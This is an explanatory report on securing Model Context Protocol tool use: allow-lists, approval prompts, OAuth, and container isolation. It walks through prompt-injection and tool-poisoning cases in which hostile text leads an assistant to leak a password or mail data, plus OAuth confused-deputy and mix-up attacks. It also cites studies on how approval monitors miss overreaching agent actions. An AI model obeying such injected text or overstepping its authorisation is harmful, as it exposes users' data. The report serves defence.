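3. Look up `Mcp-Name` in the list of permitted tools. `add_comment` is there.
4. Compare `Mcp-Param-Repo` with the permitted repository, and refuse the call if they differ or the header is missing. This call fails here.
5. Forward any request that has passed every check.

If nobody compared the header with the body, a program could deceive the gateway by putting `fetch_issue` in the header and sending the server `add_comment` in the body. The specification therefore requires servers that read the body to reject any request where the two don't match. Older versions lack this rule, so Model Context Protocol recommends the version check in the first step. A company that still uses older clients has to reject them or have the gateway read their messages in full.

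This comparison protects an honest server from a misleading request. A malicious server can ignore the rule, or give a harmful action the name `fetch_issue`. Filtering by tool name is therefore useful only if the company has good reason to trust the server.

Some calls are also hard to filter by their headers. Clients can copy text, whole numbers and true-or-false values into headers, but not lists, so a gateway that reads only headers can't check the recipients if an email tool takes them as a list. Tool names with unusual characters arrive encoded. If the gateway doesn't decode them, an allow-list blocks the call because the encoded name isn't on it, but a deny-list might let a forbidden tool through.

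A gateway that only filters calls leaves a blocked tool's definition in the server's tool list, so tool shadowing remains possible. To prevent this, the gateway has to remove the tool from the list before the client receives it, which means reading and changing the response body.

The headers make filtering more efficient, but a gateway could already apply the same rules by reading the body. The original Model Context Protocol proposal lists lower delay and less computation as the benefits. The gateway still has to decrypt the connection, since encryption covers the headers as well as the body.

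### GitHub Copilot and Claude Code

Major hosts let an organisation restrict servers centrally. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) describes a settings file for Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, in which an administrator lists permitted servers by web address, start command or name. Copilot enforces the list in its own app, on the command line and in Visual Studio Code. It blocks a server if the configuration is malformed or the server can't be verified. If several policies apply, a server must satisfy all of them.

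GitHub includes names only for convenience, because users can rename servers. Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization*, which covers the coding assistant Claude Code, also warns that a name "is not a security control", since a user can call any server `github`.

In GitHub's second method, a company runs its own registry and permits only the servers listed there. GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* says this method checks only names or IDs, so a user can bypass it by editing a configuration file. GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company* recommends the settings file instead and says that developing the registry method isn't a priority.

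By default, Claude Code users can connect any server. An administrator can install a fixed set of servers or let users choose from an approved list. The list is binding only if the administrator also turns on `allowManagedMcpServersOnly`. Otherwise, Claude Code adds the entries in each user's own settings to the company's list, so users can approve servers themselves.

For local servers, both Copilot and Claude Code compare the whole start command, including every argument. This matters because OX Security found that some command allow-lists could be got round. An exact match prevents a user from adding an argument to an approved command, but it doesn't check what the command runs. Anthropic's sample list includes these two entries:

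```json
{ "serverCommand": ["npx", "-y", "@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem", "."] }
{ "serverCommand": ["python", "/usr/local/bin/approved-server.py"] }
```

The entry for the filesystem server names a package without a version, so it permits whichever release the package runner fetches. The Python entry permits whatever program is in the file it names, so anyone who can edit that file can replace the server. Neither Copilot's allow-list nor Claude Code's supports hash entries, which would detect the replacement.

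Anthropic's documentation also lists servers that the restrictions don't cover. Connectors that the Claude desktop app passes to its own coding sessions follow separate organisation settings. The allow-list doesn't apply to built-in servers, such as the one that controls Chrome, or to most servers that the company itself installs. Version 2.1.259 widened this last exception, so some company-installed servers that an allow-list had blocked could start without notice after the update, unless the administrator had also put them on the deny-list.

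### ChatGPT and Codex

OpenAI's business products offer finer control than a list of allowed servers. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, ChatGPT administrators can permit an app's read actions and write actions separately. They can also automatically enable all new actions, only new read actions, or none. The second option is safe only if every new action is correctly classified as read or write. Some apps lack these controls, so administrators can only manage access to the whole app.

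ChatGPT also has allow-lists for arguments. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* gives the example of an email tool that may write only to addresses in an approved domain. Another limits `fetch_issue` to repositories that match `^openai\/.*`. This pattern blocks other owners' repositories but allows all of the organisation's own, public or private. A similar pattern with Acme's name, applied to `add_comment`, would have allowed the public comment that Acme's policy blocked.

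The model can read these rules before it writes a call, so it can explain to the user why a request isn't possible and suggest another. ChatGPT enforces the rules separately, so the protection doesn't depend on the model following them. OpenAI also lets the builder of a workspace agent, an assistant shared within a company, add argument rules for that agent alone.

The ChatGPT rules for custom MCP servers don't directly govern Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, on the command line or in code editors. Codex permits a server only if the server's name and identity both match an entry in a separate file, described in OpenAI's *Managed configuration*. The identity is the web address for a remote server and the start command for a local one. OpenAI's example entry for a local server gives only the program's name, without arguments. If Codex checks only that name, an entry for a general launcher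 such as `npx` would permit almost any package.

The same file can list the domains that commands in Codex's sandbox may contact. These rules apply to commands and might not confine a local MCP server. For a remote server, a network list can only control whether the client can reach it, and the operator can forward any data the server receives.

OpenAI's documents differ on what a ChatGPT setting called Manage Domains restricts. The whitepaper says it limits external calls to approved domains, which sounds like a network allow-list. The help page says it limits which email accounts members can use to connect an app. Administrators should test the setting before relying on it.

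Allow-lists can also miss skills. Disabling an app in ChatGPT doesn't necessarily remove the skills that came in the same plugin. If a plugin contains only skills, enabling it for the workspace makes it available to other eligible members, even if their role shows it as disabled.

Codex and Copilot also differ in how they handle failures. Codex can download the company's rules when a user signs in, but if the download fails and there is no valid stored copy, it starts without them. This lets developers keep working during an outage, but it can also leave them working without the allow-list. A company that can't accept this can install the rules as a file on each computer.

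### Would these lists have stopped known attacks?

An argument rule that let the email tool write only to the company's own domain would have stopped Invariant Labs' email demonstration, in which a malicious addition tool led the model to send a message to the attacker. The host would have refused the call however convincing the hostile text was. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the most successful kind of attack changed an argument in a call the user wanted. Argument rules target these attacks, but they help only if the attacker needs a value outside the permitted range.

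The same rule wouldn't have stopped `postmark-mcp`, because the server added the blind copy after the call. A server list could have kept the package out if whoever approved entries had noticed that Postmark hadn't published it.

In the MCPoison attack on Cursor, the attacker replaced an approved start command but kept the server's name. An administrator's list that matched exact commands would have blocked the replacement, but one that matched only names would have allowed it, as Cursor did. None of these lists would have protected a ClawHub user who pasted the attacker's script into an ordinary terminal, because the script did not run through the host.

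The hosts' documents describe rules rather than test results, but Maloyan and Namiot's isolation experiment gives some idea of how strict rules affect both attacks and agents' work. Compared with asking the user to approve each flow of data between servers, blocking every flow stopped about 23 more of every hundred attacks that tried to spread between servers. Agents also completed about 26 fewer of every hundred tasks.

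That is a lot of lost tasks, but a total block is a crude rule. An allow-list that named the flows a team needs would probably lose fewer, though it would also give attackers some permitted routes, as in Acme's third call. The experiment didn't test such a list, so we don't know how many tasks it would save or how many attacks it would let through. The loss also depends on the work. Acme's policy barely affects a developer who fixes bugs in the web shop, but it would stop the assistant from answering a question in a public repository.

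### Servers that nobody approved

A server allow-list works only in hosts that read it. If Acme restricts Copilot, a developer who also uses another coding assistant can connect a forbidden server there. Coding agents also sometimes install servers themselves, as in some of the sessions Glow Labs examined, so employees may have unapproved servers without knowing it.

A company therefore needs to know what is already in use before it writes a list. Claude Code can report which servers and tools people use if the administrator sets up monitoring and turns on the option to include server and tool names. These records cover only Claude Code, so the company has to collect the same information from every other host. They also leave out servers that start but are never used, and those can still do harm.

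A firewall can fill part of the gap by blocking connections to remote servers that aren't on the list, whichever host makes them. It can't stop a local server from starting, but it may limit where that server can send data.

According to Anthropic, if a new policy blocks a server that somebody already uses, the server disappears from Claude Code's list without a warning. The user may think the software is broken and try another host, where no policy applies. Anthropic advises administrators to tell affected users in advance which servers they are blocking.

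### Who approves the entries?

One objection to allow-lists is that somebody still has to decide whether each server is safe. If they approve a malicious server by mistake, it has the company's approval on every computer.

An allow-list of servers contains no evidence about the servers on it, and the host's maker may not supply any either. Anthropic reviews connectors against its listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but it doesn't audit the security of any MCP server. OpenAI doesn't verify custom apps. The person who approves an entry therefore has to find out who published the server, what code it runs and how it behaves.

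An allow-list can improve the decision to trust a server by moving it from individual employees to an administrator. The administrator can check the publisher, read the code and try the server in a sandbox before anyone depends on it, and one careful review can serve a thousand employees. Without a list, each employee might make the same decision in a few seconds during other work. The company also knows whom to ask when a server turns out to be harmful, and can remove it everywhere by deleting one entry.

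The objection is weaker for tool and argument rules because they are easier to write. To write Acme's policy, an administrator had to know which repository the assistant needs, but didn't have to predict the hostile text in issue 42 or judge whether the model would obey it. The rule for `repo` still blocked the public comment.

But these rules take work. A company with 50 servers that each offer ten tools has 500 tools to consider, even before it writes rules for the tools' arguments. Tools that send data out or change something are a sensible place to start.

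Broad entries can save administrators time, but they let other people add servers and tools that the administrator has never seen. One entry in Anthropic's sample list, `https://*.internal.example.com/*`, permits every server under the company's internal domain, including any that a colleague sets up later. ChatGPT's option to enable all new actions lets an app's developer decide which tools the company uses.

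## Does asking the user before each call catch a bad one?

The comment with the database password satisfied every rule in Acme's policy, but a developer who read it first might have refused to send it. Many hosts ask the user before making a call. But in a test with 1,053 people, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command. In a smaller experiment, people refused more bad requests when the prompt gave them more information, but they took about twice as long to decide.

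### What the specification asks of hosts

Nearly all of the Model Context Protocol specification's rules on approval are recommendations, including the one that a person should be able to deny any call. Hosts should show which tools the model can use and when it uses one, and display a call's arguments before sending them. They should also ask for confirmation, but one passage recommends this for operations in general and another only for "sensitive" ones, without defining the word.

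The one firm requirement that affects approval is the rule that clients must distrust a tool's labels unless they trust its server.

### What an approval covers

A host can ask the user to approve a server, a tool or a single call.

| Approval | What the user can judge | What can happen later without another prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Its name, its address or start command, perhaps its list of tools | The model reads the server's tool definitions, and some hosts also allow calls |
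| Tool | Its name and description, perhaps the arguments of the first call | Any call to that tool, with any arguments |
| Single call | The arguments, if the host shows them in full | Nothing, because the next call needs a new approval |

An "always allow" button turns approval of one call into approval of every later call to that tool. Suppose Acme's assistant tries to post a harmless comment on issue 42. The developer reads it and clicks "always allow" for `add_comment`. The next comment contains the database password, and the host sends it without prompting the developer, so no person reads the text before it is posted.

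Some hosts let the user approve a type of action for a whole session instead of approving each call. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. Hostile text can still arrive later in the session, after the user has approved. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) concludes that both "always allow" and session-wide approval reduce interruptions by silently widening what the agent may do.

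Users may also approve far more than they realise. Someone who allows every command that begins with `python` allows almost anything, because the model can write the program that Python runs. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of users in its internal traffic had done this. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), almost half of active command-line users had written rules that approve some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were about as broad as the `python` one. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

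A host can't safely treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, and they warn that users may keep approving out of fatigue. A refusal is ambiguous too, because the user may object to one command or to the whole approach. An agent that assumes the user objects only to the command may try to do the same thing another way. The researchers recommend that hosts let users say which they mean.

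Even a careful user depends on the host to display the request accurately. An approval window can show something different from what the model receives. The protocol does not require the two to match, according to *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026).

### Using labels to decide when to ask

A host can avoid asking about every call by using annotations, the specification's term for the labels that servers attach to their tools. Four annotations describe a tool's behaviour. The table is based on an explanation by Model Context Protocol.

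| Annotation | Meaning if true | Value if missing | What a host might do if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something | True | Warn the user first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems or people | True | Check the result for hostile text |

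If a server provides no labels, the host should assume by default that its tools can change or destroy things, are unsafe to call repeatedly, and reach outside systems. Many servers provide no labels, so a host that follows these defaults will ask the user about even their harmless tools. Hosts differ in how strictly they follow the defaults.

Honest labels for `add_comment` might look like this:

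```json
"annotations": {
  "readOnlyHint": false,
  "destructiveHint": false,
  "idempotentHint": false,
  "openWorldHint": true
}
```

A comment changes the issue but deletes nothing, so a host that asked the user only about destructive tools would post the password without approval. Skipping approval for read-only tools is also risky, because a tool that only fetches web pages can still leak data.

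When developers first proposed the labels, Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created the protocol, wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and leaving each client to decide how much weight to give it.

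The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol have since defended the compromise. They write that a company that runs its own servers can trust their labels and let read-only tools run without a prompt, but that a label from an unknown server isn't enough reason to skip the prompt. They also write that these labels, which the protocol calls annotations, "aren't enforcement" and that anyone who needs a guarantee should use network controls or a sandbox.

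Spahr-Summers's objection is strongest for labels that remove a prompt, so a host should skip a prompt only when the label comes from a trusted server. A host can act on any server's label that marks its own tool as destructive with little risk, since the worst result is an unnecessary prompt.

About a year after the labels appeared, hosts had made little use of them. No MCP client displayed them in approval prompts or let users filter tools by them. The closest equivalent the maintainers found was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users enable. That figure doesn't measure how much harm the mode prevents.

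In April 2026 the Model Context Protocol project chartered a group to study annotations, with facilitators from GitHub and OpenAI. The group can only make recommendations. One open question in its charter is whether tool results should carry labels too. If they did, a host could require approval for any outgoing message after the model had read text from an untrusted source.

A host could also label tools itself. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a model classify tools from their names, descriptions and input schemas. In a simulation, rules that banned one kind of action missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% of the others. Yan used ordinary tools, so the error rate could be higher for a server whose descriptions are written to mislead the model.

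### Do people notice a bad request?

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most requests are probably harmless, and a careful reviewer would approve those too, so these rates don't show that people are careless. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but they may reject a plan because it is poor rather than dangerous.

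Planting a bad request is a better test. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The drop suggests habituation, meaning that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the result compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk. Anthropic published the result to support replacing most prompts with an automated check.

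Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether better approval prompts help. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hostile text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into `report.csv`, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, so the user has to know what went into the file to see the problem.

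The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt. Each person judged six legitimate requests and six bad ones.

| What the prompt showed | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
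| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Showing the arguments, as the specification recommends, seems to help, but people still approved more than two in five bad requests. The last prompt's advantage over the full log may be due to chance, since each group had only 20 people. That prompt also depends on software that tracks where a file's contents came from. In a separate test, the software detected 89.2% of violations.

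More informative prompts take longer to read. Someone who answered 100 a day would spend over an hour on them at the full log's median time, compared with 27 minutes for the short description. Half of the requests in this experiment were bad. People see far fewer bad requests at work, so they have less reason to be suspicious, which may partly explain why Anthropic's testers did so much worse.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was highest, at 36%, for access to the internet, external services or connected tools, the category closest to MCP calls. It was 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files.

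Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. The survey didn't use a random sample, and it relied on self-reports.

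Poor prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and the user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without a prompt. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to decide properly. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

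Salerno and colleagues cite older studies of similar prompts on phones and in browsers. In some, Android users paid little attention to permission requests and often didn't understand them. In others, people noticed security warnings less after seeing them repeatedly. An agent's request can be harder to judge than a phone app's request to use the camera, because the user also has to decide whether the action fits the task.

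None of the experiments tested whether users notice a call caused by a poisoned tool definition, such as the misdirected email in Invariant Labs' demonstration. Even a user who read every call carefully couldn't have caught the blind copies that `postmark-mcp` sent.

### Asking less often

In Yan's experiment, showing people fewer prompts didn't help them catch bad requests, although it should help if people miss them because they see too many prompts. The participants, who didn't work in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group had to review every action and approved 40.3% of the seven that went beyond the task. For a second group, a model handled the routine actions and left ten for the user to review. This group approved 46.1% of the same seven actions.

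People in a third group first set their own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then saw about 11 prompts each and approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The comparison with this group is weaker because Yan added people to it after random assignment had ended, and their own rules determined which prompts they saw.

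The unrequested actions weren't attacks, and some users may have wanted them. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling. That group spent less than two and a half minutes on all 18 decisions, so the experiment provides little evidence about fatigue over a working day.

Claude Code's auto mode removes most prompts and has a second model check actions instead. It blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. The human testers refused only six commands that it allowed, so using both checks would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

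The model did somewhat worse on real cases. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 agent actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. When it missed an action, it had usually identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. Anthropic concedes that auto mode may be worse for someone who carefully reads every request, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

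## How do limited credentials and isolation contain a bad tool?

Limiting what a malicious tool can reach can still protect a user who has approved it. Limited credentials restrict what the tool can do in the user's online accounts, and isolation restricts what a local server can do on the user's computer. For example, a malicious mail tool with a read-only token can't send or delete messages, but it can still read the whole mailbox. Its network access largely determines whether it can send the contents elsewhere.

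### How a remote server gets permission

Remote MCP servers that require a login are supposed to use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on a user's account without learning the password. An authorization server gives the program an access token, a string that the program sends with each request. This server may belong to the MCP server's operator or to a separate login service.

Suppose a user connects an assistant to a mail server at `https://mail.example.com/mcp`. Simplified from Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the process has five steps.

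1. The client sends a request without a token. The mail server refuses it, and its reply tells the client where to find the authorization server and usually which scopes to request. This keeps a client that only needs to read mail from also requesting permission to send it.
2. The client identifies itself to the authorization server with a client ID, which is linked to a list of return addresses. The authorization server can then refuse to send the result of the login to any other address.
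3. The client invents a random secret and opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser. The request contains a hash of the secret, the scopes and the mail server's address. The user logs in there, so the client never sees the password, and the user can refuse.
4. If the user agrees, the browser returns to the client with a one-time code. The client exchanges the code and the original secret for a token. Someone who intercepted only the code couldn't do this.
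5. The client sends the token with every request. The mail server checks that the token is genuine and current, that it was issued for this server, and that its scopes cover the request. This blocks expired tokens, tokens stolen from other services, and actions the user never authorised.

The refusal in the first step might look like this:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
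  resource_metadata="https://mail.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
  scope="mail:read"
```

Many tokens contain readable data with a signature from the authorization server. In this case the data could be:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "user-17",
  "aud": "https://mail.example.com/mcp",
  "scope": "mail:read",
  "exp": 1790000000
}
```

The fields give the issuer, the user, the audience (the service the token is for), the scope and the expiry time.

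If the assistant's token only covers reading mail and the user later asks it to reply to a message, the mail server rejects the call and identifies the missing scope. The client can then ask the user for a token that covers both reading and sending. The Model Context Protocol recommends starting with few scopes and adding others this way, so that a stolen token gives an attacker less access.

If the server's first refusal names no scopes, the client requests every scope the server lists. The maintainers chose this because a general-purpose client can't judge which scopes it needs, while the user can decide on the consent page. But people often approve bad requests in experiments, so the consent page is a weak safeguard. It would be safer for the server's author to list only the basic scopes.

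### What a valid token doesn't show

A valid token shows that the user once gave this client certain permissions on this server, not that the user wanted a particular call. If hostile text on a web page leads the model to search the mailbox for passwords, the client attaches the same token it would use for a legitimate search, and every check in the fifth step passes.

The scopes of the token a client sends to a malicious MCP server don't restrain the server, because its operator controls the code that checks them. The server is limited by the second token it holds, which it uses to access the mail service. The mail service checks that token itself, and the MCP server can't change the result.

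Second tokens of this kind are common. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 81 of the 119 servers tested obtained access to an outside service on the user's behalf. To find out what such a server could do, a user has to read the outside service's consent page.

### The confused deputy

An MCP server that passes requests on to another company's service is called a proxy. Some proxies register with that service once and use the same client ID for all their users and all their clients. An attacker can exploit this if the proxy also lets anyone register a new client. Model Context Protocol describes the attack:

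1. The user connects an ordinary assistant to the proxy and approves the proxy's access to, say, a calendar service. The calendar service stores a cookie in the user's browser to remember the approval.
2. The attacker registers a client with the proxy and gives a return address on the attacker's own website.
3. The attacker sends the user a link that starts a login for the new client.
4. The user clicks the link. The calendar service finds the cookie for the proxy's client ID, skips the consent page and sends a code to the proxy.
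5. The proxy exchanges that code for a calendar token, creates a code of its own and sends it to the attacker's address.
6. The attacker exchanges the proxy's code for a token and can use the calendar as the user.

The proxy is a confused deputy because it uses its legitimate access to the calendar for the attacker. The secret from the third step of the normal login doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker started this login and chose the secret. The calendar service can't detect the attack either, because the proxy uses the same client ID for all its clients.

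The proxy can prevent the attack by asking the user to approve each new client before contacting the calendar service, as the specification requires. The proxy's consent page has to show the client's name, the scopes and the return address, so the user would at least see an unfamiliar client requesting access. The proxy also has to record which client the user approved, because a cookie that recorded only that the user had consented would allow the same attack.

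### Token passthrough

In token passthrough, an MCP server accepts a token that was issued for another service and forwards it there. Suppose a company's file service issues a token to an assistant, and the assistant sends it to an MCP server that searches files:

1. The MCP server receives the token but doesn't check its audience.
2. It forwards the token with a request to the file service.
3. The file service finds a valid token and returns the files.

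Developers may find this convenient because the MCP server needs no login of its own, but anyone who has stolen a file-service token can use it through the MCP server. The file service may also log the request under the wrong program, and limits that depend on knowing the caller may fail. An attacker who takes over the MCP server gets tokens that work directly at the file service and at any other service that accepts them.

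For these reasons, the specification forbids MCP servers to accept or forward tokens issued for anything else. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a server that needs the file service must obtain a separate token for it. The file service can then recognise the MCP server as the caller and withdraw the server's access without affecting the assistant.

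A malicious server can ignore the ban, so clients must send a server only tokens from that server's own authorization server. The client must also name the intended MCP server whenever it requests a token. This protects the user only if the authorization server supports the feature and writes the name into the token. Otherwise, an MCP server may be unable to check whether a token was meant for it.

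### Checking who issued the code

For most of its history, OAuth connected many clients to one service. MCP often connects one client to many servers, as Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* points out, and each server may have a different authorization server. This makes a mix-up attack easier. In such an attack, the user starts to connect a malicious MCP server, whose authorization server redirects the browser to the real login page of the user's mail service. The user approves, and the mail service returns a code. The client treats the code as if it came from the attacker's authorization server and sends it there, together with the secret. The attacker can exchange both for a token to the user's mail.

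Since July 2026, a client has to record the expected issuer before it opens the browser. If the reply names a different issuer, the client stops. In the example, the client would have recorded the attacker's authorization server, but the reply would name the mail service, so the client would not send the code.

The check has a gap because authorization servers are advised but not required to include their names. If the honest server omits its name and hasn't advertised that it would include it, the client proceeds anyway. The maintainers expect to make the name mandatory in a later version.

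The Model Context Protocol (MCP) now also requires clients to store registration credentials under the name of the authorization server that issued them. If an MCP server switches to another authorization server, the client can't present the old credentials there. It has to register again, or report an error if the registration was set up by hand. An attacker who redirects the client to a new authorization server therefore doesn't receive credentials meant for the old one.

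The new version also discourages open registration, in which any program can obtain a client ID on request. The preferred replacement is the address of a web page controlled by the client's maker, where the authorization server can look up the client's name and return addresses. An attacker can't add a return address to that page. But desktop applications usually receive the code at an address on the user's computer, and the Model Context Protocol specification warns that another program on that computer could use the application's ID and collect the code. The consent page would show the legitimate application's name.

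### Permission from an employer

When employees log in to each server separately, each employee decides which servers may use company data. The Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension moves this decision to the company's identity provider, the system that handles staff logins. The extension became stable on 18 June 2026, according to mcp.directory's *MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization, Explained (2026)* (2026).

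An employee logs in to the host with a company account. When the client needs access to an MCP server, it requests a signed statement about the employee and the server from the identity provider. The identity provider checks the request against company policy, which may consider factors such as the employee's department, and denies it if the policy doesn't allow access. If access is allowed, the client exchanges the statement for an access token at the MCP server's authorization server. The employee doesn't see a consent page for the individual server.

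Enterprise-managed authorization prevents an employee from connecting a personal account to a work tool by mistake. It also lets the company remove access in one place when someone leaves. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* says that removal takes effect immediately. But in the published sequence, the MCP server doesn't contact the identity provider during a call, so a token issued earlier could keep working until it expires.

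Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. Model Context Protocol lists Claude and Visual Studio Code among the clients that support it, and Asana, Figma and Linear among the servers. Support is optional for identity providers, clients and servers.

The extension removes a prompt that many employees would probably have approved without reading. But it also connects every permitted server at the first login, including ones the employee may never use. Each server brings its tool definitions and possibly access to private data, so a policy that permits many servers could help create the combination of conditions that allows data theft. An administrator can reduce this risk by giving each department only the servers it needs.

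### How servers handle credentials in practice

The protocol doesn't require servers to authenticate anyone, and many don't. Zhou and colleagues used two search engines for internet-connected devices and confirmed 7,973 live remote MCP servers.

| How the server checks callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

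An API key is a password that a program uses. It typically works until somebody replaces it, whereas an OAuth access token can expire within an hour.

The researchers looked at a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations, so the 40.55% doesn't mean that two in five servers leak valuable data. But one of the servers they looked at was a company's internal customer database, which gave anyone who connected over 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

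*Exposed by Design* reports that 91.8% of 414 servers lacked OAuth in July 2026. This figure includes servers protected by a fixed key, so the comparable share in Zhou and colleagues' data is 69.55%. The two studies found their servers in different ways, which may explain the remaining gap between the two figures. *Exposed by Design* also counted 687 tools that could run commands on the server's computer without access controls.

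Using OAuth doesn't guarantee a safe login. All 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested had at least one flaw. In 114, anyone could register a client with any return address, so an attacker could register their own address and send a user a link. If the user approved the request, the authorization code would go to the attacker. On 72 servers, the consent page didn't show the return address, so a user had little chance of noticing. And 81 servers accepted logins with the protective secret missing or weakened.

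These results probably overstate the problem among OAuth servers in general. The researchers tested only servers with open registration, and strict company access controls kept them out of another 316. Still, 1,118 of the 2,428 OAuth servers advertised open registration.

Local servers depend more on long-lived keys. The security company Astrix examined more than 5,200 open-source servers, and Skverer (2025) reports in *State of MCP Server Security 2025* that 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on long-lived keys and 8.5% used OAuth. It isn't clear whether the 53% refers to all the servers or only to those that needed credentials. Astrix released a product for managing these keys along with the survey.

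Users often keep such keys in plain text. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) notes that backup software may copy the files to cloud storage, and that a flaw in an unrelated program can expose the keys. Some developers publish keys in a server's code, where *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* found working keys for AI services that anyone could use at the owner's expense.

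Companies sometimes give all their employees the same key. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) points out that replacing a shared key means changing every employee's settings, so a large company may put this off even after a leak. The paper also describes servers that offer either full access or none. For example, Snowflake's official database server had a tool that accepted any database query. To permit only sales reports, a company would have to restrict the database account or write a narrower tool.

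These surveys show how servers check callers, but none measured how many servers request broader scopes than they need. A server with a well-built OAuth login can still request access to a whole mailbox to find one message.

### Confining a local server

A local server normally gets its keys from environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. In its survey, Astrix found that 79% of API keys reached servers this way. A program can read all the variables it receives, so a host that passes on its whole environment may give a weather server the keys to a database. Shen and colleagues describe an attack that collects keys this way, and another in which a code formatter searches nearby folders for files containing passwords.

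A container can prevent both. It runs a program with its own set of files, separate from the user's, and only the variables that the host chooses to pass. This command uses Docker, a common container program, to start an invented file server:

```bash
docker run -i --network none \
  -v /home/ana/budget:/data:ro \
  files-server:1.4.2
```

The server can read the `budget` folder but can't change it (`ro` means read-only), and it can't open Ana's other files. It has no network connection. The `-i` option keeps standard input open, so the host and server can still exchange messages.

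Each restriction also takes away something useful.

| Restriction | What a malicious server loses | What the user may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The user's other files, programs and browser logins | Tools that rely on them, such as an extension that uses an existing company login |
| One read-only folder | Files elsewhere and the ability to change any | Help with a document in another folder, or saving an edited one |
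| No network | Its own connection for sending data out or fetching more code | Any tool that needs an online service, such as a weather lookup |
| One permitted network destination | Direct connections to other addresses | Features that use other sites, until somebody adds them to the list |

The file server can work almost normally in a tightly restricted container because it only needs to read one folder. A coding tool is harder to confine because it may need to edit the project, run other programs and download packages. Each exception lets a malicious version do more harm. The Model Context Protocol guidance recommends that hosts start with minimal access and let users grant particular folders or network access when a tool needs them. This keeps the default safe but adds approval requests. The guidance includes no test results, so it doesn't show how often confined servers fail or how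 many attacks confinement stops.

Malicious code can also escape a container through a flaw in the core of the operating system, which the container shares with other programs. The container doesn't confine the model either, so the model can still pass the budget to a mail server in another call.

### One mail tool under three sets of limits

Suppose a user installs a local MCP server that summarises unread mail. It works as described, but its author hid code in it that tries to steal messages and misuse the account. The server holds a token for the user's mail service, and the mail service checks the token's scopes correctly.

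A tool that summarises mail could be given a token with full access to the account, or one that permits only reading. A network rule could restrict the read-only tool further by blocking all outgoing traffic except to the mail service, which the tool must reach to fetch mail.

| What the hidden code tries | Full-account token | Read-only token | Read-only token, other traffic blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
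| Read every message | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Delete messages | Succeeds | Refused | Refused |
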